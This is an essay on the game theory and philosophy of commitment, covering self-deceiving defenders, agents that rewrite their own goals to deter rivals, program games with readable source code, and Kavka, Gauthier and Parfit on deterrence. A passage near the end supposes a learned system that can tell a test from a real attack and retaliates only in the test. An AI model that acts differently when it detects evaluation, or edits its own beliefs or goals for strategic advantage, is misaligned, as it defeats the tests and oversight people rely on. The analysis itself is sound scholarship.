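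Now suppose the defender fixes its prior at a 30 per cent chance of attack in every period, and the attacker knows this. When the alarm sounds, the defender thinks an attack is about 79 per cent likely, so it always retaliates. When the sensor is silent, it puts the chance at about 5 per cent and does nothing. The attacker's average payoff would now be −8.7 from attacking and −1 from staying quiet, so it stops attacking. The defender still retaliates after false alarms and loses 0.2 per period as a result, a third of what it lost before.

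This leaves the attacker worse off, because the defender now strikes it by mistake in 10 per cent of periods instead of about 2.5 per cent. The attacker's average payoff drops from −0.28 to −1, a larger loss than the defender's gain of 0.4.

Any fixed prior between 10 and 90 per cent has the same effect. Above 90 per cent, the defender retaliates even when the sensor is silent. The attacker then gets −10 whether or not it attacks, so the defender's suspicion no longer deters it, and the defender loses at least 2 per period.

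*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about retaliation under uncertainty. It models a defender that receives an unreliable signal about which of several attackers struck it, as can happen in cyberwarfare. In this model, committing to a retaliation policy in advance improves deterrence, but the best policy does not always involve more retaliation after every signal.

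### Why accurate learning would undo the gain

The suspicious defender still uses its sensor, but it no longer learns how often attacks come. If it did, it would lose its advantage. Suppose it held its 30 per cent estimate as if it had seen three attacks in ten periods, and then found out after each new period whether an attack had occurred. After 20 periods without one, its estimate would have fallen to 10 per cent (3 in 30). After one more, it would judge an alarm more likely to be false than real and stop responding to alarms. The attacker would then have reason to attack again.

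The belief deters the attacks that would have made it true, so a defender that follows the evidence will see no attacks and abandon it. A, the optimist at the lake, has the same problem. It takes 1/2 because it believes B takes nothing. If A notices that B is taking 1/4, its best reply drops to 3/8, B responds by taking more, and the two eventually return to 1/3 each.

Heller and Winter suggest that learning can sometimes reinforce a useful bias, depending on what the agent learns from. If people copy the beliefs of those who do well, a useful false belief can spread, but someone who checks it against the facts will drop it. Heller and Winter mention that people avoid such checks, for example by reading partisan newspapers, relying on biased experts or adopting ideologies that dictate what to think of others.

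A false belief can also survive if the agent never sees evidence against it. Suppose the defender believes its sensor is perfect and cannot tell, even afterwards, which alarms were real. Alarms sound in 10 per cent of periods, so it concludes that attacks come in 10 per cent of periods and that it is answering every one. It behaves exactly like the defender with the fixed prior, but its belief fits everything it sees.

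Ordinary learning can get stuck in this way without any deliberate edit. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) simulates 2,000 advertisers estimating both their baseline sales and how much advertising adds. They all start with the same correct model and an initial estimate centred on the truth. After 5,000 periods, their estimates of what advertising adds have almost stopped changing, with 56 per cent of advertisers overconfident about their baseline and 44 per cent underconfident. An advertiser that keeps its spending near one level learns little about what a different level would do. But chance determines the direction of each error, so an agent that wants a particular error has to produce it deliberately.

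A belief that can adapt may be more useful than a fixed one. He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, compare agents that hold one unchangeable belief about a game with agents that learn from experience but rule out the truth from the start. In some environments, no single fixed belief outperforms an accurate view across all the games an agent might face, but a flexible wrong view does. Their best example resembles what psychologists call the illusion of control. The agent thinks results depend only on its own actions, so it does not give way to its opponent, but it still learns from results which action suits the game. Against an opponent with accurate beliefs, it ends up choosing in each game the action that would have been best to commit to.

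### The leaky agent

In 2009 the cryptographer Wei Dai raised the question of deliberate false belief with a story about selling a house. The owner has to leave town and hires an estate agent who is honest and hard-working but cannot keep a secret. If the owner tells him the lowest acceptable price, buyers may find out and offer little more than that. Most people would lie and give the agent a higher figure. Dai then supposed that the agent is the owner's future self, and asked whether the owner would choose to believe the lie if technology made this possible.

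Some readers objected that this need not involve a lie, since an owner can decide not to sell below a certain price. Dai revised the story so that the bank will repossess the house if it doesn't sell by a deadline. The lowest acceptable price is then the remaining mortgage debt, which is a matter of fact, and the owner would gain by believing the debt is larger than it is.

Suppose the owner owes $200,000, and the only buyer values the house at between $200,000 and $300,000, all values equally likely. The buyer learns what the owner believes he owes and offers exactly that amount if the house is worth it to him. An owner who knows the truth sells for $200,000 and has nothing left. One who believes he owes $250,000 sells half the time and has $50,000 left when he does, an average gain of $25,000. No other belief gives a higher average. However, if the buyer would pay at most $240,000, this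 owner would refuse even that, though it would leave him $40,000.

Readers suggested that the owner could instead stop leaking, or sign a contract with a third party that forbids a low price. One reader argued that a rational owner who remembers inflating the figure would correct for it, so the trick works only if he forgets or cannot make the correction. Dai thought he would probably take the false belief if the profit were large enough and he didn't care much about the truth on that subject. He added that if everyone did the same, their bargaining advantages would cancel out, but the false beliefs would still do harm.

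### The dispute over where beliefs come from

Dai had developed the idea in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, where he suggested that people are leaky agents of their genes. Since others can often tell what we believe, evolution should have given us beliefs that are useful for others to see, as well as beliefs that are true. He argued that these useful beliefs can still be consistent, because for any consistent set of beliefs and observations, one can work backwards to a prior that would have produced those beliefs from those observations. He thought the pressure for useful, consistent beliefs would only grow as people got better at finding and removing contradictions.

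Hanson agreed that people probably evolved to hold beliefs that make a useful impression, but replied that we should drop a belief once we know it came from this source. Dai then asked about a future in which people edit their beliefs for advantage and also edit themselves so that keeping those beliefs no longer seems irrational to them. Hanson answered that people might well choose to be irrational, which he would not prefer but did not find abhorrent.

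*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews the mathematician Robert Aumann's well-known result that two rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior and each knows what the other thinks, because each treats the other's opinion as evidence. In the sensor example, an attacker could therefore talk an honest defender out of its suspicion if the two shared a prior, but not if the suspicion were part of the defender's prior. Dai's theory thus offers a reason why people with good intentions keep disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson thought that much real disagreement comes from people's prior belief that they reason better than others, and that people disapprove of such priors when they notice them in someone else.

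Hanson's argument about origins rests on a condition he calls pre-rationality. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks us to imagine an agent before it knows which prior it will receive. At that stage it has a "pre-prior", which covers both events in the world and the process that hands out priors. The condition is

q(E | p) = p(E)

where q is the pre-prior, E is any event and p is the prior the agent receives. Learning that it has been given p should lead the agent to exactly the probabilities that p contains.

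The condition is demanding. If two astronomers have the same data but different priors about whether the universe is finite, each must believe that his own prior would have been different if the universe had been different, and that the other's prior tells him nothing beyond what his own does. Neither can believe this if he thinks their priors differ because they randomly inherited different genes for optimism. Hanson also considers someone who is firmly convinced that fleas sing, then learns that an experiment altered his brain to give him odd beliefs. Most people would think he should drop the conviction.

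Dai tested the condition with a simpler case in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether an AI will believe that a second coin has a 0.6 or a 0.4 chance of landing heads. Hanson's condition requires the AI to believe that the second coin is more likely to land heads when the first toss gave it the optimistic prior of 0.6. But the tosses are independent, so no pre-prior can both satisfy the condition and describe how the AI got its prior.

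A belief chosen for its effect on an opponent fails the test even more clearly. In the sensor example, an agent that understood the game in advance would expect attacks in 10 per cent of periods if its beliefs were accurate and in none if it fixed its prior at 30 per cent. The condition requires a 30 per cent chance of attack given that prior, but the real chance is zero. The defender's suspicion makes an attack less likely, whereas the coin toss is unrelated to the event it leads the AI to expect. By Hanson's standard, a defender that remembers why it became suspicious has a strong reason to stop being suspicious.

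It is less clear what could make the defender act on that reason. Hanson suggested that an agent that fails the condition should change its prior to the one the condition requires. Dai replied that this doesn't help the optimistic AI. Judged by its own pre-prior, its actual prior looks correct and only the prior it might have received looks wrong, so it keeps the prior it has. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later review of the dispute, agrees with Hanson that something seems wrong with such an AI, but accepts that the AI may break no law of probability. The review describes a hypothetical robot whose beliefs are sometimes altered by cosmic rays, and proposes building it to repair itself when it sees signs of this damage, but gives no general rule for doing so. Hanson answered that it is too much to expect a complete method for becoming rational, and that one can still add constraints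 one at a time.

Dai seems right that a useful false belief can be consistent. A defender that is certain of a 30 per cent chance of attack in every period, whatever its records show, does not contradict itself. But Hanson's argument shows that the defender must also forget why it adopted the belief, or be unable to see why that matters, and must ignore a long run of periods without an attack. An agent that normally examines its own beliefs would have to exempt this one.

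### Comparing a false belief with an added goal

A false belief and a new goal can have the same effect on a single decision. An agent weighs each outcome by its probability times its value, so raising the probability and lowering the value by the same factor changes no choice, as Hanson points out in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. The spite weights that matched misjudgements of the rival's catch are another example. The effects differ when the agent also uses the belief for something else.

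Suppose an insurer offers the suspicious defender a policy that pays 4 after every attack and costs 1 per period. At a 30 per cent chance of attack, the policy seems worth 1.2, so the defender buys it. There are no attacks, so it never pays out. The defender now loses 1.2 per period, twice as much as it would have lost with accurate beliefs and no insurance. Similarly, the owner who thinks he owes an extra $50,000 may sell his car or turn down a better job in another city. Anyone who knows the truth can profit by betting against a person with a fixed false belief.

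These other decisions often involve no opponent to influence, so holding the false belief brings no advantage. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), an earlier version of He and Libgober's paper, points out that when agents face a problem alone, those with a correct model do at least as well in the long run as those with a wrong one, unless the data cannot distinguish between the models.

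The defender could instead keep accurate beliefs and acquire a taste for revenge. Suppose striking a real attacker gives it a satisfaction worth 8, while striking an innocent party gives it none. It is then willing to answer an alarm that has only a one in six chance of being real. In equilibrium, attacks fall to about 2 per cent of periods and the defender answers 28 per cent of alarms, as it did at first. If it could bind itself to a policy without changing its goals or beliefs, it could stop the attacks altogether by answering 30 per cent of alarms.

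| Defender | Periods with an attack | Alarms answered | Average loss per period, by original payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 10% | 28% | 0.60 |
| Prior fixed at 30% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Accurate beliefs, revenge worth 8 | 2% | 28% | 0.17 |
| Binding policy | 0% | 30% | 0.06 |

The vengeful defender still suffers some attacks, because it would not retaliate if it knew there were none. But it does slightly better than the suspicious defender, and it can correctly estimate the value of insurance and decline to buy it. The binding policy does best because it responds to only as many alarms as deterrence requires, whereas the suspicious defender responds to all of them.

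An added goal can also do wider damage. A general wish to hurt rivals would affect all the defender's dealings with them, and the defender might edit itself further to pursue that wish. But a goal is easier to limit to specific cases than a belief about the facts. The defender can want revenge on those who attack it and leave its other goals unchanged. If it tried to limit its false belief by using 30 per cent when an alarm sounds and the true figure everywhere else, the 30 per cent would become a rule for answering alarms rather than a belief about attacks.

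Knowing where a goal came from also undermines it less than it would a belief. In his exchange with Dai, Hanson argued that beliefs are about the world and should change only when the world or one's information about it does, while preferences are about oneself. Dai doubted that the two differ so much, since someone might also want to give up a taste for bitter food after learning that an experimenter had implanted it. But that person would not be mistaken about anything in having the taste, whereas the suspicious defender is wrong about how often attacks come and can learn this from its own records.

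## What the other side must see, and how long the change must last

The challenger stayed out because it knew about the defender's revenge motive, and the secret attacker gave up because it knew about the defender's suspicion. An agent considering editing itself therefore has to estimate how likely others are to notice the edit and to believe that it is real and will last.

### How often the challenger has to notice

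Suppose the challenger notices the revenge motive with probability q and stays out if it does. Otherwise it attacks, and the vengeful defender retaliates and gets 0. Measured by its original payoffs, the defender averages 5q. It would have got 2 without the change, so the change benefits the defender only if q is above 0.4.

Some challengers will attack even after noticing the change, perhaps by mistake or because they have more to gain than the table shows. If challengers who notice attack with probability e, the defender averages 5q(1 − e), which must exceed 2 for the change to benefit the defender. When e is 0.2, q must be above 0.5. When e is 0.6 or more, the defender doesn't benefit even if every challenger notices.

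When actions vary by degree, a small change can work against a less attentive opponent. At the lake, suppose B notices A's spite with probability q and otherwise takes its usual 1/3. If A adopts a weight of −1 and takes 1/2, its average payoff is 1/12 + q/24, which exceeds the original 1/9 only if q is more than 2/3. But A loses very little when B misses slight spite, so for any q above zero, a slight enough spite raises A's average payoff, though the gain may be tiny. When q is 0.4, A's best take is 0.375, which raises its average payoff by just over 1 per cent.

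The option of bluffing raises this threshold, because an exposed bluffer can still yield. If a bluff works with probability b, becoming vengeful is better than bluffing only if

q > 0.4 + 0.6b

If challengers see through every bluff, real vengefulness again has to work more than 40 per cent of the time to be worthwhile. If bluffs work 80 per cent of the time, it has to work more than 88 per cent of the time. Pretending is therefore the better choice where others can hardly tell the difference.

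### When nobody can see the change

A challenger that cannot tell which defenders are vengeful has to judge by how common vengeful defenders are. It stays out if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 3/7, the same threshold as for a single defender that retaliates only some of the time.

In a large population of defenders who all look alike, challengers attack everyone if fewer than 3/7 of the defenders are vengeful. The vengeful then get 0 and the others get 2, so vengefulness dies out. If more than 3/7 are vengeful, challengers stay out and every defender gets 5, including those who would have yielded. Deterrence then survives as long as nobody attacks. But if challengers sometimes attack by mistake, the vengeful do worse than the others because they retaliate. Their share shrinks until it falls below 3/7, and challengers then attack everyone.

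Several economists have proved general results of this kind. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya assume that individuals meet at random and act on whatever preferences they have, and that only the payoffs from those actions determine which preferences spread. They conclude that the population must end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Odd preferences can survive, but only if they don't disturb such an equilibrium. The theorem alone would not rule out deterrence in the challenger's game, because one of that game's two Nash equilibria has the challenger staying out in the face of planned retaliation. Ruling out deterrence also requires occasional mistaken attacks.

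Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, assume that a society splits into many subgroups whose members cannot see each other's preferences. In their model, self-interest withstands the arrival of a small number of people with other preferences in almost any standard environment, and in many environments it prevails from any starting mix of preferences. Alger explains that concealment matters because an opponent who cannot see someone's preference can adapt only to the mix of preferences in the population.

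The size of the population matters too. Alger and Weibull conclude from their survey that evolution favours self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, so that rare types almost never meet each other. In small groups, vengeance can survive because a vengeful individual may hurt its rivals more than itself. But an agent that edits itself and judges the result by its original payoffs gains nothing from its rivals' losses.

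### Rare glimpses and blurred ones

Most real cases lie between seeing the other side's preferences perfectly and not seeing them at all. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied these cases in 2007, for games with finitely many options. They found that when preferences are hidden, every strict equilibrium (one in which any player who deviated alone would do worse) is stable. But some of these equilibria stop being stable if players see each other's preferences perfectly even on rare occasions.

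A prisoner's dilemma from Alger and Weibull's survey shows how this can happen. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a few newcomers enter a population where everyone defects. They cooperate when they recognise one of their own and defect otherwise. When two newcomers meet, each independently recognises the other 10 per cent of the time, so at least one cooperates in 19 per cent of meetings. In those meetings their average payoff is 2 instead of 1, which raises their average over all meetings with each other to 1.19. Against everyone else they get 1, like the rest of the population, so they do better overall and spread.

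These newcomers lose nothing when nobody recognises them, because they then behave like everyone else. The vengeful defender, however, loses when a challenger fails to notice its motive, so being noticed occasionally is not enough and q must be above 0.4.

A noisy signal about an opponent's preferences has a different effect from a rare one. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable, however often players receive it. With such a signal, the newcomers would mostly end up cooperating with defectors.

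Distorted preferences can persist when players see each other's dispositions somewhat inaccurately. In an example related to the lake, Heifetz and colleagues let players observe each other's overconfidence, meaning how much each overrates the return on its own effort, with a random error of limited size. The limit matters because some observations can then come only from a player who really is overconfident. The population still becomes overconfident, to the same degree as it would if players observed each other perfectly. The economists could not extend this result to games in general, because games with imperfect information, like repeated games, usually have too many equilibria.

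In *Equilibrium Vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2006) ask the same question about revenge. In their game, one player can walk away, which leaves both with 0, or trust the other. The other can then cooperate, which gives both 1, or cheat, which gives the cheat 2 and the victim −1. In their numerical example, a vengeful victim then gives up 2 to reduce the cheat's payoff by 4. Players make mistakes in 5 per cent of their moves and misread the other's temperament 10 per cent of the time.

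When vengeful players are fairly rare, they average 0.42 and the others average slightly less than zero, because people cooperate only with those who look vengeful. Once more than three-quarters of the players are vengeful, people cooperate with everyone. The others then average 0.86 and the vengeful players 0.76, because the others never give anything up to take revenge. The vengeful share therefore tends to return to three-quarters. A second stable outcome has no vengeful players and almost no trust. A population that starts there has trouble leaving it, because a handful of vengeful players is too few to change how anyone treats them.

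Friedman and Singh then let the strength of vengefulness evolve, assuming that strong vengefulness is easier to recognise than weak. They found that the sharper people's perceptions are, the less vengeful the vengeful players become. An agent facing inattentive opponents may therefore need a stronger taste for revenge than deterrence alone requires, so that they notice it.

### Mimics and costly displays

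In Friedman and Singh's game, a player who looked vengeful but never took revenge would do better than either type. They call this the Viceroy problem, after the butterfly that resembles the Monarch, and they regard it as unsolved for large populations without close-knit groups.

A fairly small number of mimics can stop a display from deterring attacks. Suppose one defender in ten is truly vengeful and displays it. If more than about 15 per cent of the remaining defenders can mimic the display, fewer than 3/7 of those who look vengeful really are. Challengers then attack everyone who looks vengeful, and the truly vengeful defenders lose their protection along with the mimics.

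A display can separate vengeful defenders from mimics only if it is harder to fake than to produce honestly. For example, it might take 4 from a mimic's payoff and 1 from a vengeful defender's. If it takes the same amount from everyone, mimics will give up more for it than the vengeful will. An unmodified defender gains 3 from looking vengeful, because it gets 5 instead of 2. A vengeful defender, by its new goals, gains only 2, because it would have got a satisfaction worth 3 from striking back.

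Heifetz and colleagues describe a model with this property, in which a player's payoff falls with the square of the gap between what it displays and what it really is. Distorted preferences survive in that model too. Visible anger may work this way in people. The Effective Altruism Foundation says in a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems that these systems lack such evolved signs and may find it harder to show what they intend.

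### What a refusal reveals

Inspection can also expose mimics. Suppose challengers attack any defender they are unsure about, but a defender can invite them to inspect it, and no mimic can pass the inspection. Every truly vengeful defender will invite inspection, so challengers can infer that a defender who doesn't is bluffing. Economists call this unravelling: when some can prove their quality, those who offer no proof reveal that they lack it.

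*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews the cases where this inference fails. A refusal reveals less if the defender may have been unable to prove anything, if proof takes substantial resources, or if an inspection would expose something else the defender has good reason to hide.

Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and the countries go to war if country 2 rejects it. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is country 2's weak point, and country 1 could then profit from a sneak attack there. A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspection. If country 1 initially thought a strong army unlikely, it offers too little and they fight, although both would have preferred a settlement.

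DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device that fixes in advance how it will act and to whom it will reveal its information. The device reveals the information only to a counterpart whose device will disclose in return and carry out the agreed actions. In the example, country 1 would learn about the army only if its device had already ruled out the sneak attack. A side that submits any other device learns nothing and faces punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such devices, the players can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least what it could get while the others were punishing it.

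### Agents that read each other's code

Devices like these need agents that can examine each other closely. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described the extreme case, a program game, in which each player submits a computer program to act for it and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. A defender could submit a program that retaliates against any attack. A challenger's program would find that instruction and stay out, so q, in the terms used above, would be 1.

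Tennenholtz showed that two such programs can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so neither player can gain by submitting something else. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, repeat a common objection that this is too fragile for practical use. Two programs that would behave identically will still defect if their code differs even slightly.

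Caspar Oesterheld's alternative is a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and does whatever that program would do against it. The small probability stops the two from simulating each other forever. Critch and colleagues instead study programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One of these defects only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will defect. If the limit is ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short, but a limit of a billion characters lets it find the proof and defect.

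Such programs can behave surprisingly even when all their code is visible. When two lenient programs meet and the limit is large, both defect. Strict programs defect unless they can prove that the other will cooperate, yet when two of them meet, both cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then one can prove the statement itself. Two strict programs are designed to cooperate if they find a proof that they will, so such a proof exists and they find it. The lenient pair finds a proof of defection in the same way. A strict program also never cooperates with one that defects, so defecting by default does better here than cooperating by default, provided the other side can read the program's code.

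An agent that can read another's code may still be unsure what the other will do. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda gives the example of two robots that make their moves by pressing a button. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the other robot will press the button its program selects. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise the same problem and add that an agent may reveal private information by showing its code. They suggest keeping that information in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that lets out only what both sides have agreed to reveal.

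Large learned systems are even harder to read. A neural network's code mostly describes how to combine numbers, and its behaviour depends on the values those numbers took during training. Comparing the numbers can establish that two systems are identical, which is all that Tennenholtz's program needs, but a challenger can't learn from the comparison how a different system would respond to an attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that a network may hold its commitments only implicitly, and that separately trained systems may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

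A challenger could instead run a copy of the defender and attack it. The challenger doesn't need to be certain of retaliation, because a probability above 3/7 is enough to deter it. But a system that could tell a test from a real attack might retaliate only in the test. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against this in their design by hiding from each program whether it is running in a simulation. If a learned system can work this out from other clues, it is a mimic in the earlier sense, and with enough such mimics, passing the test would no longer deter challengers.

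### How long the change must last

A challenger that is sure the defender wants revenge today must still ask whether the defender will want it after an attack. An agent that can edit itself once may be able to do so again, and by its original payoffs the defender would do better to remove the desire for revenge as soon as the challenger attacks.

This conflicts with a safeguard that helped at the lake, where A could avoid drifting into ever greater spite by judging later edits by its original payoffs. A defender that does this will drop its revenge motive just when it needs it, and a challenger that knows this will attack. If the defender judges by its new goals, it will keep the motive, because retaliating is worth 3 under those goals, but it will have lost its protection against further edits that its original self would regret.

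The same problem arises at the lake if A can change back. Once B has cut its take to 1/4, A's best take by its original payoffs is 3/8, which earns it roughly 0.141 instead of the 0.125 it gets by staying spiteful. If B expects A to change back, B has no reason to cut its take that far. B needs evidence that A will stay spiteful until the fishing is over.

The lock does not have to be perfect, just as the defender does not have to be certain to retaliate. The defender can leave itself up to a 4/7 chance of changing back.

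An agent that cannot change back has no way to correct a mistake. Suppose the challenger's game will repeat for ten periods, and the defender does not know whether challengers can see its motive. If they can, the defender gains 3 per period by being vengeful. If they can't, it loses 2 per period. A permanent change is worthwhile only if the defender thinks the probability that they can see its motive is above 40 per cent. If it could try vengefulness for one period and drop it after an attack, it would risk losing 2 for a chance of gaining 30, and the change would be worthwhile at any probability above about 6 per cent.

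But a challenger that can see the motive may also see the plan to review it. It can attack in the first period, lose 4, and then gain 3 in each of the remaining nine periods because the defender has stopped retaliating. The attack would yield a net gain even if the game lasted only three periods, so a review meant to test whether the motive deters attacks would stop it from deterring them.

A fixed expiry date avoids this, because the challenger cannot bring the date forward by attacking. A defender whose motive lasts three periods is safe for those three if challengers can see the motive, and loses at most 6 if they can't. When the term ends, the defender can use what it has learned to decide whether to renew. A shorter term reduces the loss from a mistake, but the defender has to convince challengers again more often.

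## Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

An agent may make itself vengeful with good reason to expect that this will deter attacks, and still be attacked. Retaliating cannot prevent an attack that has already happened, and if no later challenger is watching, it only does harm.

A failed threat raises three questions, which can have different answers: whether the defender was right to make the change, whether it is right to act on it now, and whether it deserves blame if it does. Philosophers took up these questions in the 1970s and 1980s mainly because of nuclear weapons, since nuclear retaliation would kill millions of people who had no part in the attack.

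### Kavka's good agent who should become worse

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, derived three odd conclusions from a definition and a moral assumption. The definition describes a "Special Deterrent Situation", in which an agent reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- It probably has to intend to harm innocent people if a terrible and unjust offence occurs, or it will not prevent the offence.
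- This intention would very probably prevent it.
- Both the offence and the threatened response would do enormous harm, and the response would do about as much as the offence or less.
- If the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to respond as threatened.

Kavka expected few real cases because the first condition fails whenever a bluff would work. But a nation might be in one if it fears that spies would expose its bluff.

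The moral assumption is that an agent should do whatever has the best expected consequences when a vast amount of harm is at stake. Kavka restricted it to cases where people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and where the agent runs at most a small risk of doing something that strict moralists always forbid, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

Kavka first concluded that forming an intention can be right even when carrying it out would be wrong. Forming the deterrent intention will probably save a great many lives and probably never lead to a killing. Most people, however, believe that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka explained that an intention normally matters only because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention influences other people before any act, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place.

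The next conclusion is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention. A good agent treats conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as settling the matter, and a rational agent does not intend what it has conclusive reasons not to do. Someone who wanted to punish the offender at any cost to others could form the intention, so only a worse person can do the right thing in these situations.

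Finally, a good agent may have to corrupt itself. Since it cannot simply decide to retaliate, it would have to start a process that it expects to change its values, such as re-education. Strategists had discussed handing retaliation to a vengeful official or an automatic machine, and Kavka treated the agent's altered future self as another delegate. He added that an agent that is already vengeful may do wrong by reforming, if reform would remove the deterrent.

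Kavka considered an objection he found in Thomas Nagel's work, that a justified sacrifice of one's integrity would not be a sacrifice of integrity. He replied that people can lose their virtue without doing wrong, by justifiably starting a process that later makes them worse. Someone who rejects the moral assumption is harder to answer. If morality is mainly about character and will, it may always be wrong to make oneself worse or to intend a massacre, and then the paradoxes disappear. Kavka conceded this, but thought such a view gave too little weight to consequences when so many lives were at stake. He admitted he saw no entirely satisfactory solution.

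### Can one intend to do what one will have no reason to do?

The claim that a good agent cannot form the intention does not depend on morality alone. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) gave an example with only money and illness at stake. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and you will be paid hours before you are due to drink. You can keep the money even if you then change your mind.

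You would happily suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you expect to reason that way tomorrow, you do not intend to drink it. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning fails too, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. The contract forbids hiring a hypnotist, arranging to forget the facts, or setting up a penalty for not drinking.

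Kavka concluded that reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational people could not form the intention just by deciding to.

An agent that can edit itself has the methods that the contract forbids. It could give itself a strong wish to drink the toxin, then pass the scan and collect the money. So the puzzle's limit on what an agent can do by making a decision doesn't apply to rewriting its goals. The edited agent will later drink the toxin, and whether its good reasons for the edit are also good reasons for drinking is an open question.

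### Gauthier's case for following through

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes how an agent would reason on this view. After the attack, the agent reconsiders its decision to make the threat. It carries the threat out if the threat was a good gamble given what it knew at the time, and if the situation is the one it foresaw.

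Gauthier's argument begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better by harvesting together, but the one whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. Once he has received help, he will gain nothing by returning it. If he always does what is best for him at the time, his neighbour will foresee this and refuse to help, and both will harvest alone. Gauthier concluded that we should judge a way of reasoning by everything it makes possible, including other people's trust, and not just by the acts it leads us to choose.

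He would therefore drink the toxin. He pointed out that, if nothing easier would convince the billionaire, it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch with a timed valve set to pour the toxin into one's mouth. Deciding to drink it and then doing so would achieve the same result without the night on the couch.

By 1994, however, Gauthier had given up his general defence of deterrence and held that an agent should honour a commitment only if it will end up better off than if it had never made one. Drinking the toxin meets this standard, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Carrying out a failed threat normally does not. The defender gets 0 by retaliating, and would have had 2 if it had never become vengeful. The farmer, by contrast, has to act after his assurance has worked.

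Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. Suppose the defender faces ten challengers, deters nine and is attacked by the tenth. If it retaliates, its payoffs still total 45, compared with 20 if it had yielded to all ten, so retaliating meets his standard. But he ruled out "apocalyptic" threats, where the defender would lose more by carrying out the threat than it could gain from the whole policy. An agent that knows it would never carry out such a threat cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier accepted that this could leave a rational agent unable to make the one threat that would save it from disaster.

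### Parfit and Lewis on separating the change from the act

Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a good reason to change oneself is not a reason to act on the change. He imagined a man whose house is being robbed. The robber will start shooting the man's children unless he opens a safe full of gold within five minutes, and the police are fifteen minutes away. Even if the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the family to stop them identifying his car. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber's best option is to flee.

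Parfit thought it was clearly rational for the man to take the drug, but that his behaviour under its influence was clearly irrational. Gauthier objected that the crazy behaviour was useful because it convinced the robber. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man now beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them, and none of this affects the robber. Under Gauthier's theory, these acts would still be rational because they come from a state that is useful to be in. Parfit found this very hard to believe.

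In Parfit's other example, a man on a desert island has enslaved another by threatening to blow them both up, and he is known to always carry out his threats. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. One day the bomber forgets this and demands a coconut under the same threat. If the former slave refuses, both will die. Parfit held that refusing would be irrational, even though becoming someone who would refuse had been rational.

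Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational. He later said that people should act on a disposition only while they still have reason to believe that acquiring it made their lives go better. Parfit replied with a version in which the disposition once saved the man's life and a rescue party has just landed. Under Gauthier's revised standard, the man should still refuse and die, because the disposition has done him more good than harm overall. Parfit's objection also weakens the case for retaliating against the tenth challenger, because if no others are coming, the defender keeps what it gained from the first nine whether or not it retaliates.

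Parfit considered a further revision, under which people should act on a disposition only while having it still benefits them. This would save the man on the island but also let the farmer break his word once his crops were in.

Gauthier mainly objects that views like Parfit's make rationality self-defeating, because a rational agent has to get around its own reasoning to get what it wants. Parfit did not see this as a fault. If a demon rewarded people for holding a false belief, the belief would be useful but still false. Similarly, irrational behaviour can bring rewards without being rational. This answers the objection, but an agent without a drug or some other way to change itself still misses out on the benefit of being irrational.

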